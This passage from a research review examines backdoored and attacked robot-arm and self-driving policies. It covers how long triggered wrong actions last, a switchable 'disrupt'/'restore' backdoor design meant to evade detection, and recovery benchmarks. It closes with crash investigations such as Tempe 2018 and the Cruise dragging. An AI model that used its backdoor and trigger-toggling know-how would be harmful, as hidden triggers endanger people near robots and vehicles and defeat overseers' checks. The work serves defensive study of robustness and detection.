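The policy without memory hardly responded to the trigger, except perhaps at the roundabout. It also crashed there in 36% of runs without the trigger, so many of the crashes after the trigger may have had other causes. But this comparison doesn't show that memory made the wrong behaviour last, because the trigger was a manoeuvre that took several steps, and a policy without memory can't detect it.

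The policy with both features crashed after an average of 1.8 to 4.4 seconds. It appears to have made one decision a second, such as to speed up or turn left, and a separate controller carried it out. The crashes therefore took only about two to four decisions, but each decision lasted much longer than a control step. Because nearly every run ended in a crash within the set duration, the experiment can't show whether the car would have gone back to driving safely.

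### Instructions that switch a backdoor off

Wrong behaviour can also end while the physical trigger is still present. Yang and colleagues proposed a second trigger that would return the agent to normal and make the backdoor harder to detect. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* tests a related idea on SmolVLA, a small VLA. The physical part of the trigger is a slightly false reading of the arm's joint positions, and a tag at the end of the written instruction determines how the policy responds to it.

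With the tag "disrupt", the first command matched the attacker's target in 67% of test images from one task and 66% from another. With the tag "restore", the first command never matched the target, and it was close to the normal command in 95% and 86% of images, respectively. The same design worked on the larger OpenVLA, where, with the "restore" tag, the policy produced the attacker's action in at most 2.6% of cases.

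On the first task, the researchers also removed both tags but left the false joint reading in place. The attacker's action disappeared, but only 24% of the commands were close to normal. The false reading seems to have disturbed the policy in some other way, which the policy had learned to ignore through the "restore" tag. Testing only for the attacker's action would have wrongly shown a full return to normal. The end of the triggered action and the return of normal behaviour must therefore be measured separately.

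The tests scored separate images, so they don't show what happens if someone changes the tag during a task. The new instruction could take effect only at the next chunk, which may be two and a half seconds away. By then the arm might have dropped or hit something.

### Removing the trigger after one step

To measure persistence directly, an experimenter would show the trigger for one step, remove it and let the policy continue to the end of the run. They would then compare this run with one from the same starting state without the trigger. The actions after removal would show whether the policy had returned to normal, and the end of the run would show whether the machine had recovered. For a policy with memory, a third run could repeat the first but restore the memory to its pre-trigger state when the trigger is removed. If the wrong actions then stopped, memory was the cause.

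Researchers rarely run this test on physical control. The grid-world experiment comes close, but a grid world has no momentum and no objects that can be dropped. In most of the car and robot-arm experiments, the trigger lasts for many steps, and Gong and colleagues repeated their one-step triggers throughout each run.

*Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) provides the closest evidence from a robot arm, although it uses a run-time attack instead of a backdoor. The researchers put an adversarial patch into the images that OpenVLA received, then removed it and let the simulated arm carry on. For comparison, they did the same with a random patch, which also hides part of the scene but isn't designed to mislead the policy. After the shorter of two exposures, the arm completed 29.4% of tasks with the adversarial patch and 55.9% with the random one. After the longer exposure, the figures were 3.0% and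 42.4%. Each exposure had only 33 or 34 pairs of runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the longer exposure runs from 24 to 58 percentage points.

OpenVLA computes its actions from the current image and the instruction, so the patch could not have persisted in its memory. The lasting effect must have come from where the patch had left the arm and the objects. Neither the size of the earlier action errors nor their tendency to keep pushing in the same direction fully explained the gap. No object left the workspace, and every failed run timed out.

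## Recovery tests on robots displaced from their normal course

A policy that behaves normally again after a trigger still has to recover from where the triggered action left the robot. Researchers have measured how well robot arms recover by jolting the arm, making it drop an object, or starting it just after a failure. None of the policies tested had a backdoor, so the results show how hard recovery is without any changes a backdoor may make to the network.

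### Dropped objects and jolted arms

The simulations in *Imagining Recovery* most closely resemble a single triggered drop. While an arm was carrying an object in one of the LIBERO-10 tasks, the researchers opened both fingers at one step and let the policy continue. In other runs they applied a random torque to all seven joints for five steps (a quarter of a second at 20 steps a second), moved the target object by 12 cm, or tipped it over before the arm reached it. Each figure in the table is the share of tasks a policy still completed over 600 runs.

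| Policy | Dropped object | Jolted arm | Object moved | Object tipped over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65.0% | 37.0% | 43.8% | 28.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 65.0% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| X-VLA | 51.2% | 60.5% | 6.2% | 9.7% |
| OpenVLA | 41.3% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.3% |

In *VLA-Corrector*, Song, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured a success rate of 93.7% for π0.5 on undisturbed LIBERO tasks, though on a broader set of tasks. Dropping the object therefore seems to lower π0.5's success rate by roughly 30 percentage points. This estimates the value difference $V(s)-Q(s,a')$ for opening the gripper, averaged over states in which the arm is carrying something. The estimate applies only to objects that survive the fall, since nothing breaks in the simulator.

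Three of the four policies did much worse after a jolt than after a drop. A drop leaves the arm in a familiar position, while a jolt probably leaves it in one that no demonstration contained. X-VLA was the exception, perhaps because it commands absolute hand positions, while π0.5 commands changes in position, which carry the error forward. But X-VLA executes up to 30 commands before it uses a new image, which may be why it rarely recovered when an object had moved.

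The researchers also disturbed a physical six-jointed arm running π0.5. It completed 58 of 60 undisturbed trials and 21 of 100 trials with one disturbance each. In 60 of the disturbed trials, the instruction changed partway through the task, and the arm completed 8. These trials provide little evidence about recovery from displacement. The other 40 disturbances were physical. In 20 trials, the software suddenly twisted all six joints, and the arm completed 9. In the other 20, an operator moved all three objects on the table, and the arm completed 4.

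A recovery method raised the number of completed trials to 90 of 100, including 36 of the 40 with physical disturbances. The researchers replayed the same recorded twists with and without the method, and the arm completed 17 of those 20 trials with it. The task was therefore still possible after the twist in at least 8 of the 11 trials that the arm failed without the method, and the policy's later actions caused those failures.

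Without the recovery method, 21 of the 79 failed trials ended in a collision or an emergency stop. The researchers explain that the arm drove into the table or an object because it kept following a plan that no longer suited the scene. With the recovery method, only 5 trials ended this way, and in one of them the twist itself had knocked the arm into clutter. The paper doesn't divide the 21 by type of disturbance, so many may have followed a change of instruction. Still, they show that an arm can get through a disturbance unharmed but hit something several seconds later. A backdoor test that stopped soon after the triggered action would miss such a collision.

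### Recovery from a robot's own mistakes

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested recovery without deliberately disturbing the robot. The SO-101 is a low-cost arm with some play in its joints and imprecise motors, so errors arise by themselves. Each policy made 20 attempts at each of four tasks: moving a pen, putting a pen in a holder, sorting coloured blocks and packing snacks into a box. A policy recovered if it restored a valid state after a failure and continued the task without help.

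| Policy | Tasks completed | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 45 of 80 | 8 of 26 opportunities | 30.77% |
| Wall-X, another VLA | 41 of 80 | 8 of 39 | 20.51% |
| ACT, an imitation policy without language training | 27 of 80 | 2 of 31 | 6.45% |
| SmolVLA | 26 of 80 | 1 of 31 | 3.23% |

π0.5 and Wall-X recovered equally often, and with so few opportunities the difference between their rates could easily be chance. The gap between these two policies and the other two is more reliable, at 16 recoveries in 65 opportunities compared with 3 in 62. The task mattered as well. Eleven of the 19 recoveries came in the packing task, and only one came in colour sorting, which offered 39 opportunities.

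The rates probably make the policies look slightly better than they are. Yu and Qiu define an opportunity as a failure event, yet ACT failed 53 attempts and they count only 31 opportunities for it, so they must have left out some failures, and they don't explain which.

Recovery rates measured on a policy's own failures may underestimate how often it would recover from a triggered action. A policy tends to make mistakes at steps it performs badly, so retrying is likely to fail too, but a triggered action can interrupt a step it normally performs well. This may partly explain why π0.5 finished 65% of tasks after a forced drop in simulation but recovered from only 31% of its own failures on the SO-101, although the robots and tasks also differed.

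In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected such mistakes on a larger scale. They ran six policies on 130 simulated tasks and saved the simulator's state after failures, which gave them 2,178 states from which the task could still be completed. They then started policies from these states, with the objects shifted by up to 2 cm and the gripper forced shut in half of the runs. Each run had a limit of 520 steps, or 26 seconds.

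The paper sorts the situations into four levels by what the robot must do before it can finish the task. The table shows success rates on each set of tasks, averaged here over the six policies in the paper's main comparison.

| What the robot must do | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: repeat the failed action | 24% | 38% | 47% | 23% |
| Level 2: adapt the action to an object that has moved or turned | 10% | 35% | 27% | 15% |
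| Level 3: first put the object back into a usable state | 11% | 24% | 6% | 13% |
| Level 4: first repair something else, such as a blocked path | 6% | 5% | 2% | 0% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed 94.5% to 98.4% of tasks from ordinary starts, depending on the set, but 15.6% to 32.6% from the failed states. Seven of the 16 level scores for π0 are identical to those for OpenVLA-OFT, which suggests a copying error, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than the individual figures.

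The low success rate at level 1 is surprising, since the scene has hardly changed and the robot only has to try again. The forced gripper position may explain part of it. An arm that starts with its gripper shut must open it before grasping anything, and ordinary demonstrations rarely begin that way. The early-closing attack in *TrapVLA* also leaves the robot with its gripper shut. The level scores combine both gripper conditions, so the size of the gripper position's effect is unknown.

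The collected runs were also difficult from the start. The average success rate across policies was 15% to 38% before the failure, depending on the set of tasks, and 0.3% to 6.7% after it. The policy might have a better chance of success after a triggered action in an easier run.

For one failed run, Liu and colleagues restarted the policy from states saved every 20 steps. It completed the task from the two states saved before the failure and from none saved afterwards. Human operators recorded successful recoveries from 413 failed states of this kind. A robot can therefore reach a state its policy cannot recover from long before it reaches one from which no recovery is possible.

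In all four sets of tasks, robots recovered less often as the number of commands executed per observation rose from 4 to 32. This is consistent with long action chunks delaying the correction of large errors.

### Returning to a familiar state

One way to help a displaced robot recover is to bring it back to a situation its policy can handle. *Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with a VLA that predicts an image of the near future and then computes actions that lead towards it.

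Before the arm moves, the policy takes about 190 seconds to predict a chain of 12 future images, starting from the undisturbed scene. After a disturbance, a small selector network compares the current camera view with up to five of these images: one from just before the current stage of the task, one from the current stage and three from later stages. It chooses the image that seems most likely to lead to success. The policy aims for that image from wherever the arm now is for its next five action chunks, then returns to predicting its own images.

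The goal comes from before the disturbance, while the actions respond to the disturbed scene. Without this change, the policy would predict the next image from an unfamiliar view and might follow a bad prediction.

Shin and colleagues tested the method by shifting the robot's hand 4 to 10 cm, moving an object 1 to 6 cm, or laying an object on its side, mostly around the moment of grasping. The unaided policy completed 91.3% of undisturbed tasks but only 56.3% after one such disturbance. With the method, it completed 74.0% of disturbed tasks when the researchers supplied the time of the disturbance, but only 64.4% when the method had to detect the disturbance from the arm's movements. Having to detect the disturbance therefore lost more than half of the gain. On a physical robot, the method completed 61.1% of 90 disturbed trials.

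The method in *Imagining Recovery* also returns to a familiar state, but it physically moves the arm, and if necessary the objects, before the policy takes over again:

1. A detector monitors the policy's internal activity and raises an alarm when it differs too much from activity in successful runs.
2. The software goes back through the recorded run to the last suitable point before the deviation.
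3. From that point it computes what the policy would do next, using artificial camera images, and stops just before the hand would touch anything.
4. It works out which displaced objects would change this imagined movement.
5. The arm puts those objects back, moves to the position reached in step 3 and returns control to the policy.

On the physical robot, a typical recovery took 9.7 seconds of planning and 8.8 seconds of movement, and only the arm had to move. This delay is usually acceptable for a robot arm on a table but too long for a car approaching an obstacle.

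Both methods need the relevant objects to be intact and within reach, and the policy must already have the skills to finish the task. Shin and colleagues exclude damaged objects and objects that have left the workspace. The robot must also be able to grasp an object to put it back. In simulated grasping trials for *Imagining Recovery*, a motion planner always picked up an upright book, but a book lying flat was too wide for the gripper. The planner picked up tipped mugs in 64% of trials and a tipped moka pot in 36%. In the LIBERO-10 tests, the researchers moved objects directly in the simulator, so no grasp was needed to put them back. With the method, π0.5 completed an average of 88.2% of the disturbed tasks, or 81.9% after allowing for failed grasps.

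### Prompting another attempt

Song and colleagues leave the robot where it is and change its instruction. Every two steps, a small network uses recent camera images, arm positions and commands to estimate the risk of failure and the stage of the task, such as approaching, grasping or placing. If the risk stays above a threshold for four checks in a row, the system discards the rest of the current action chunk. It then adds a recovery instruction for that stage to the original instruction, or a general one if the stage is unclear. The same policy follows the combined instruction for up to 100 commands, and then the system restores the original wording.

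The four checks span six steps, or 0.3 seconds at 20 steps per second. That is soon enough for the robot to retry a missed grasp, but an object released from half a metre has almost landed by then.

In simulation, Song and colleagues added noise to the commands and moved both the target object and its destination by 10 cm. Under these combined disturbances, the method raised success from 70.9% to 80.2%. They did not test a neutral added sentence, so the gain may come partly from discarding the old chunk and from looking more often, every three commands instead of five. On a physical robot, success rose from 82.5% to 88.3% when they moved the target object during the task. With 120 trials per version, this difference of seven trials could be due to chance.

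A retry changes the scene less than moving everything back does, so it can work only if the policy can grasp the object in its present position and nothing blocks the way. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the robot had to pick up some cream cheese that was close to a bowl. Although the policy had trained on recovery demonstrations, it repeatedly reached for the cheese and hit the bowl each time. Telling such a policy to try again would probably make it hit the bowl again.

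*ReCoVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limitation by training a separate corrective policy for each known type of failure. When a vision-language model identifies the failure, the matching policy adds corrections to the main policy's commands. This raised success from 36.7% to 66.7% on three simulated tasks, and the system achieved 61.7% on a physical robot. Each figure comes from 60 trials. The corrections work only for failures that the researchers have already reproduced in simulation. If a triggered action caused a new kind of failure, the main policy would continue without correction. The vision-language model also uses five images taken 15 seconds apart, so it is suited to detecting that a can has fallen but not to preventing the fall.

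### From clean policies to backdoored ones

If a backdoored policy acts like a clean one as soon as the trigger is gone, these results also describe its chances of recovery. One wrong action could then ruin a task even if the policy acted as a clean one would from then on. An external recovery method might often let the robot finish the task.

The weak point is the assumption that the two policies match in displaced states. Researchers usually compare them from ordinary starts, where both have plenty of training data. Let $V_c$ and $V_b$ be the success rates of the clean and the backdoored policy with no trigger in view, $s$ an ordinary state and $s'$ the displaced one. The loss that a triggered action causes in the backdoored robot is

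$$V_b(s)-V_b(s')=[V_c(s)-V_c(s')]+[V_c(s')-V_b(s')]-[V_c(s)-V_b(s)].$$

Recovery tests on clean policies measure the first bracket. Ordinary backdoor tests measure the last, which is usually small. Neither measures the middle bracket, which is the difference between the two policies in the displaced state. Suppose a clean policy's success rate is 95% from ordinary starts and 65% after a drop, while a backdoored policy's is 94% and 40%. The triggered drop then lowers the backdoored policy's success by 54 points, compared with 30 for the clean policy, but the ordinary test shows a difference of only one point.

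A backdoored policy may recover from displacement differently than a clean one, even if the two perform alike in normal runs. A learned policy can be stable in normal runs but unstable outside its training states. Ordinary scores are also a poor guide to recovery. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Wan2-Policy beat GR00T-N1.5 by 14.4 percentage points on the ordinary LIBERO-100 tasks but was 5 points behind it when starting from failed states. Backdoor training can also include displaced positions followed by more of the attacker's actions, so the policy might learn to treat the position itself as part of the trigger.

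The backdoored policy could also be better at recovering from errors, but nothing in its training would normally make it so. Results from clean policies are therefore stronger evidence that a triggered error can ruin a task than that a backdoored robot will recover from one.

Experimenters could measure the middle bracket directly in simulation. They would train several clean and several backdoored policies from the same initial model and the same ordinary demonstrations. They would show each backdoored policy the trigger for one action chunk, remove it and save the simulator's full state, including the speed of every moving part. They would then run both kinds of policy from each saved state, with no trigger in view, any memory cleared and the same time remaining. Liu and colleagues' software already saves and restores failed states in a similar way.

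The starting states should include some caused by jolts and drops unrelated to the trigger. If the backdoored policies did worse only in states that followed a triggered action, that would suggest they had learned to associate those states with the attack. If they did worse everywhere, backdoor training would seem to have weakened recovery in general. A human operator should attempt to recover from the same states, to identify those from which a capable controller still can. The experimenters should record collisions as well as completed tasks.

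Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points near a success rate of 50% would take about 400 independent runs of each kind of policy, which is easy in simulation but laborious on a physical arm. A smaller physical test could follow the design of *Imagining Recovery*, with matching layouts and the same recorded twist for both policies.

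## Crash investigations of single decisions in deployed vehicles

Investigators can't rerun a road crash from a saved state, but the vehicle's logs often record, several times a second, what the software detected and commanded. The vehicles in this section had no known backdoor, but ordinary software errors made them brake too late, move when they should have stayed still, or brake for no reason, as a triggered action might.

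### Tempe, 2018: a second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software, with a safety driver at the wheel, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The timeline below comes from the crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

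| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the SUV's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the SUV's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
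| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the SUV's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; alarm sounds, gentle slowing planned |
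| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | – | Driver takes the wheel |

Each time the woman's label changed, Uber's software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't tell that she was walking steadily across the road. It assumed that unknown objects stood still and that vehicles and bicycles followed their lane, and it didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. No single wrong label caused the crash. A tracker can filter out a brief perception error only if it keeps the object's history, and Uber changed the software after the crash to keep that history.

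The braking delay was a single design decision. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but the driver got no alert that it had begun. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the speed of impact.

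Its deceleration also could not exceed 7 m/s² or build up faster than 5 m/s² per second, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds.

### Which moments in Tempe were recoverable

By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the SUV was just under 50 m away when the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. It needed about 42 m to stop within Uber's limits, so its last chance to stop was about 2.2 seconds before impact.

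The SUV itself could brake harder. Tempe police estimated its average braking capacity on that road at 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 21 m. The SUV was about 22 m away when the software detected the emergency. Full braking at that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 14 mph, assuming the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond. After the one second in which the software suppressed braking, the SUV was less than 4 m away, and even instant full braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 36 mph.

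Removing the suppression alone would have helped less than these figures suggest, because deceleration would still have built up slowly. Braking at once would probably have lowered the impact speed only to the low 30s mph. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and let deceleration build up four times as fast. With both changes, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph, and IIHS estimates that a pedestrian's risk of death is far lower at that speed than at 39 mph.

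The SUV might have missed the woman without stopping, because she was still walking and a short delay could have let her get clear. Uber had disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking turned on, varying the woman's movement in 20 ways. The system started to brake 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The SUV missed her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

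Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the company had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reconstructed the crash on a closed course with a dummy and the same model of car, and the factory system either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the impact speed. The evidence is fairly strong that, only a fraction of a second before Uber's software recognised the emergency, the crash could still have been avoided or at least made much less severe.

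The driver had a clear view of the woman for the full 5.6 seconds. The driver looked down towards her phone about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

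### San Francisco, 2023: moving off after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines. The times below are relative to the robotaxi's first contact with the pedestrian.

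| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it; the robotaxi is moving at 18.4 mph |
| −0.41 s | The software predicts a collision |
| −0.25 s | It sends steering and braking commands at 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph; the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
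| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins |
| 5.8 s | The software registers the wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 s | The robotaxi stops for good |

The robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian if it had started braking when she entered its lane, even allowing for the delay in its brakes. The braking command came half a second later. As in the stopping-distance calculations, that was enough to turn a near miss into a collision close to full speed.

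The decision to move off was a separate error. To work out what had happened, the software needed good tracking data from just before the impact, but it had recognised the pedestrian only intermittently, and the robotaxi's own body hid much of her from its laser scanners. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the software misjudged her location, which part of the car had hit her and the car's own location. As a result, the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

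The robotaxi moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, which is one control step at 20 steps a second. It then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. The car in Tempe was running out of time to avoid harm as it approached, but the stationary robotaxi could have waited for its remote assistants. They connected within about 5 seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the robotaxi should have needed their permission to move.

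Feedback ended the manoeuvre early. The pedestrian's body resisted the movement, the wheel slipped, and the software responded to the slip by slowing the car. Without this response, the robotaxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. But the software never recognised that a person was underneath, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car made its final stop seven seconds after moving off, so one wrong decision led to a long series of wrong commands.

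The pedestrian survived with serious injuries. Counting only crashes would leave out the harm that the second decision added. Exponent reported no hardware or software failure, so the components worked as designed, but the design could not handle the situation.

### Unexpected braking without a crash

Cars also brake when nothing is in the way, an error drivers call phantom braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, has investigated it in several models. The largest set of reports concerns Tesla's cruise control and driver-assistance systems. NHTSA closed its Tesla investigation on 29 June 2026, and its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) listed 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, with no crashes or injuries.

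The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over 1 to 3 seconds at highway speed. A controller running at 20 steps a second would issue 20 to 60 wrong commands in a row in that time. If a car loses 20 mph steadily over 2 seconds, a car following at constant speed gets about 9 m closer. A driver who follows two seconds behind at 65 mph has a gap of about 58 m, which is usually enough room. NHTSA likewise found that the braking had not reduced the distance to following vehicles enough to cause a collision.

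This is good evidence that even a few seconds of wrong braking often do no harm on a highway. It is weaker evidence that the software can recover by itself, because drivers typically ended the braking by pressing the accelerator, which could not happen in a car with nobody at the wheel. The agency also states that closing the case does not mean it found the cars free of safety defects. New reports fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 up to the closing date.

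Other investigations did find crashes. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) covers hard braking by Cruise's robotaxis. The remaining cases concern automatic emergency braking, which brakes when it detects an imminent collision. Two NHTSA documents titled *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* cover the Honda Insight and Passport (2025) and the Volkswagen Atlas (2024). The counts of reports about the Atlas come from *Volkswagen Preliminary Evaluation PE23017*, a page on the website CarComplaints. For the Honda CR-V and Accord, the table uses only complaints sent directly to NHTSA.

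| Vehicles | Reports or events | Crashes | Incidents with injuries | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed without action, June 2026 |
| Cruise robotaxis | 7,632 | 10 | 4 | Closed after a recall, August 2024 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 1,294 | 31 | 50 | Upgraded to an engineering analysis |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 | 3 | 2 or 3 | Upgraded to an engineering analysis, January 2025 |
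| Volkswagen Atlas | 264 | 2 | 8 | Upgraded to an engineering analysis, December 2024 |

An engineering analysis is a more detailed stage of investigation and does not mean that a defect has been found. The Honda and Volkswagen figures are owners' allegations or reports that may relate to the problem. For the CR-V and Accord, reports from all sources totaled 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles* reports that the investigation covers almost 3 million vehicles. In a separate class action over phantom braking in these two models, a jury found for Honda, according to the Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*.

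Injury reports outnumber crash reports both for the CR-V and Accord and for the Atlas. Sudden braking may have hurt some occupants without a collision, so a crash count can understate the harm.

The Cruise figures look most like a failure rate, at one crash for every 763 events, but the events include all hard braking above certain thresholds, whether or not it was appropriate. If only a tenth of the events were errors and all ten crashes came from those, the rate would be one crash for every 76 errors.

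The recall also suggests that the errors were more likely in some driving situations than in others. Two of the three causes Cruise gave for the unexpected braking involved a road user close behind the car. The software could mispredict that road user's path, or the car's sensors could become less precise at such short range. Either error would make the car brake when the road user behind had little room to react.

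NHTSA also examined robotaxis that had stopped and could not continue. None of the cases it reviewed led to a crash or injury, although the agency notes that the risk depends heavily on where the car is stopped.

### Why crash records can't give the share of harmless errors

Investigators opened the Tempe and San Francisco cases because people had been hurt. Such cases can show how an error leads to a crash, but the share of errors that do so is

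$$P(\text{crash}\mid\text{error})=\frac{P(\text{error}\mid\text{crash})\,P(\text{crash})}{P(\text{error})},$$

where each probability refers to one trip. Investigations help to estimate how many crashes involved an error, and accident statistics give the number of crashes. The denominator also requires a count of the errors after which nothing happened.

Uber's test vehicles had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians. The crash report does not show how often the software misjudged a crossing pedestrian's path on those trips, so it cannot be used to calculate what share of such errors were fatal. If the software had made the error on 500 trips, one fatal crash would put the share at 0.2%. If it had made the error on only five, the share would be 20%.

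The San Francisco logs contain a risky decision that did no harm. Earlier in the same crossing, the pedestrian had walked through the robotaxi's lane while it accelerated towards her from 5.5 to 13.5 mph. The software had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman considers the acceleration a possible breach of California's traffic rules, but the decision probably became known only because of the collision five seconds later.

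Companies also influence what gets into the record. According to Cruise, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

Complaints about phantom braking include many harmless errors, but only those that drivers notice and bother to report. Owners might report a sudden loss of 15 mph, but they are unlikely to report hard braking that lasts a single control step. Errors that short are likely to be missing from both crash reports and complaints, unless they happen in a critical state. Counting them would require logs from whole fleets and a check of each command against what the car should have done.
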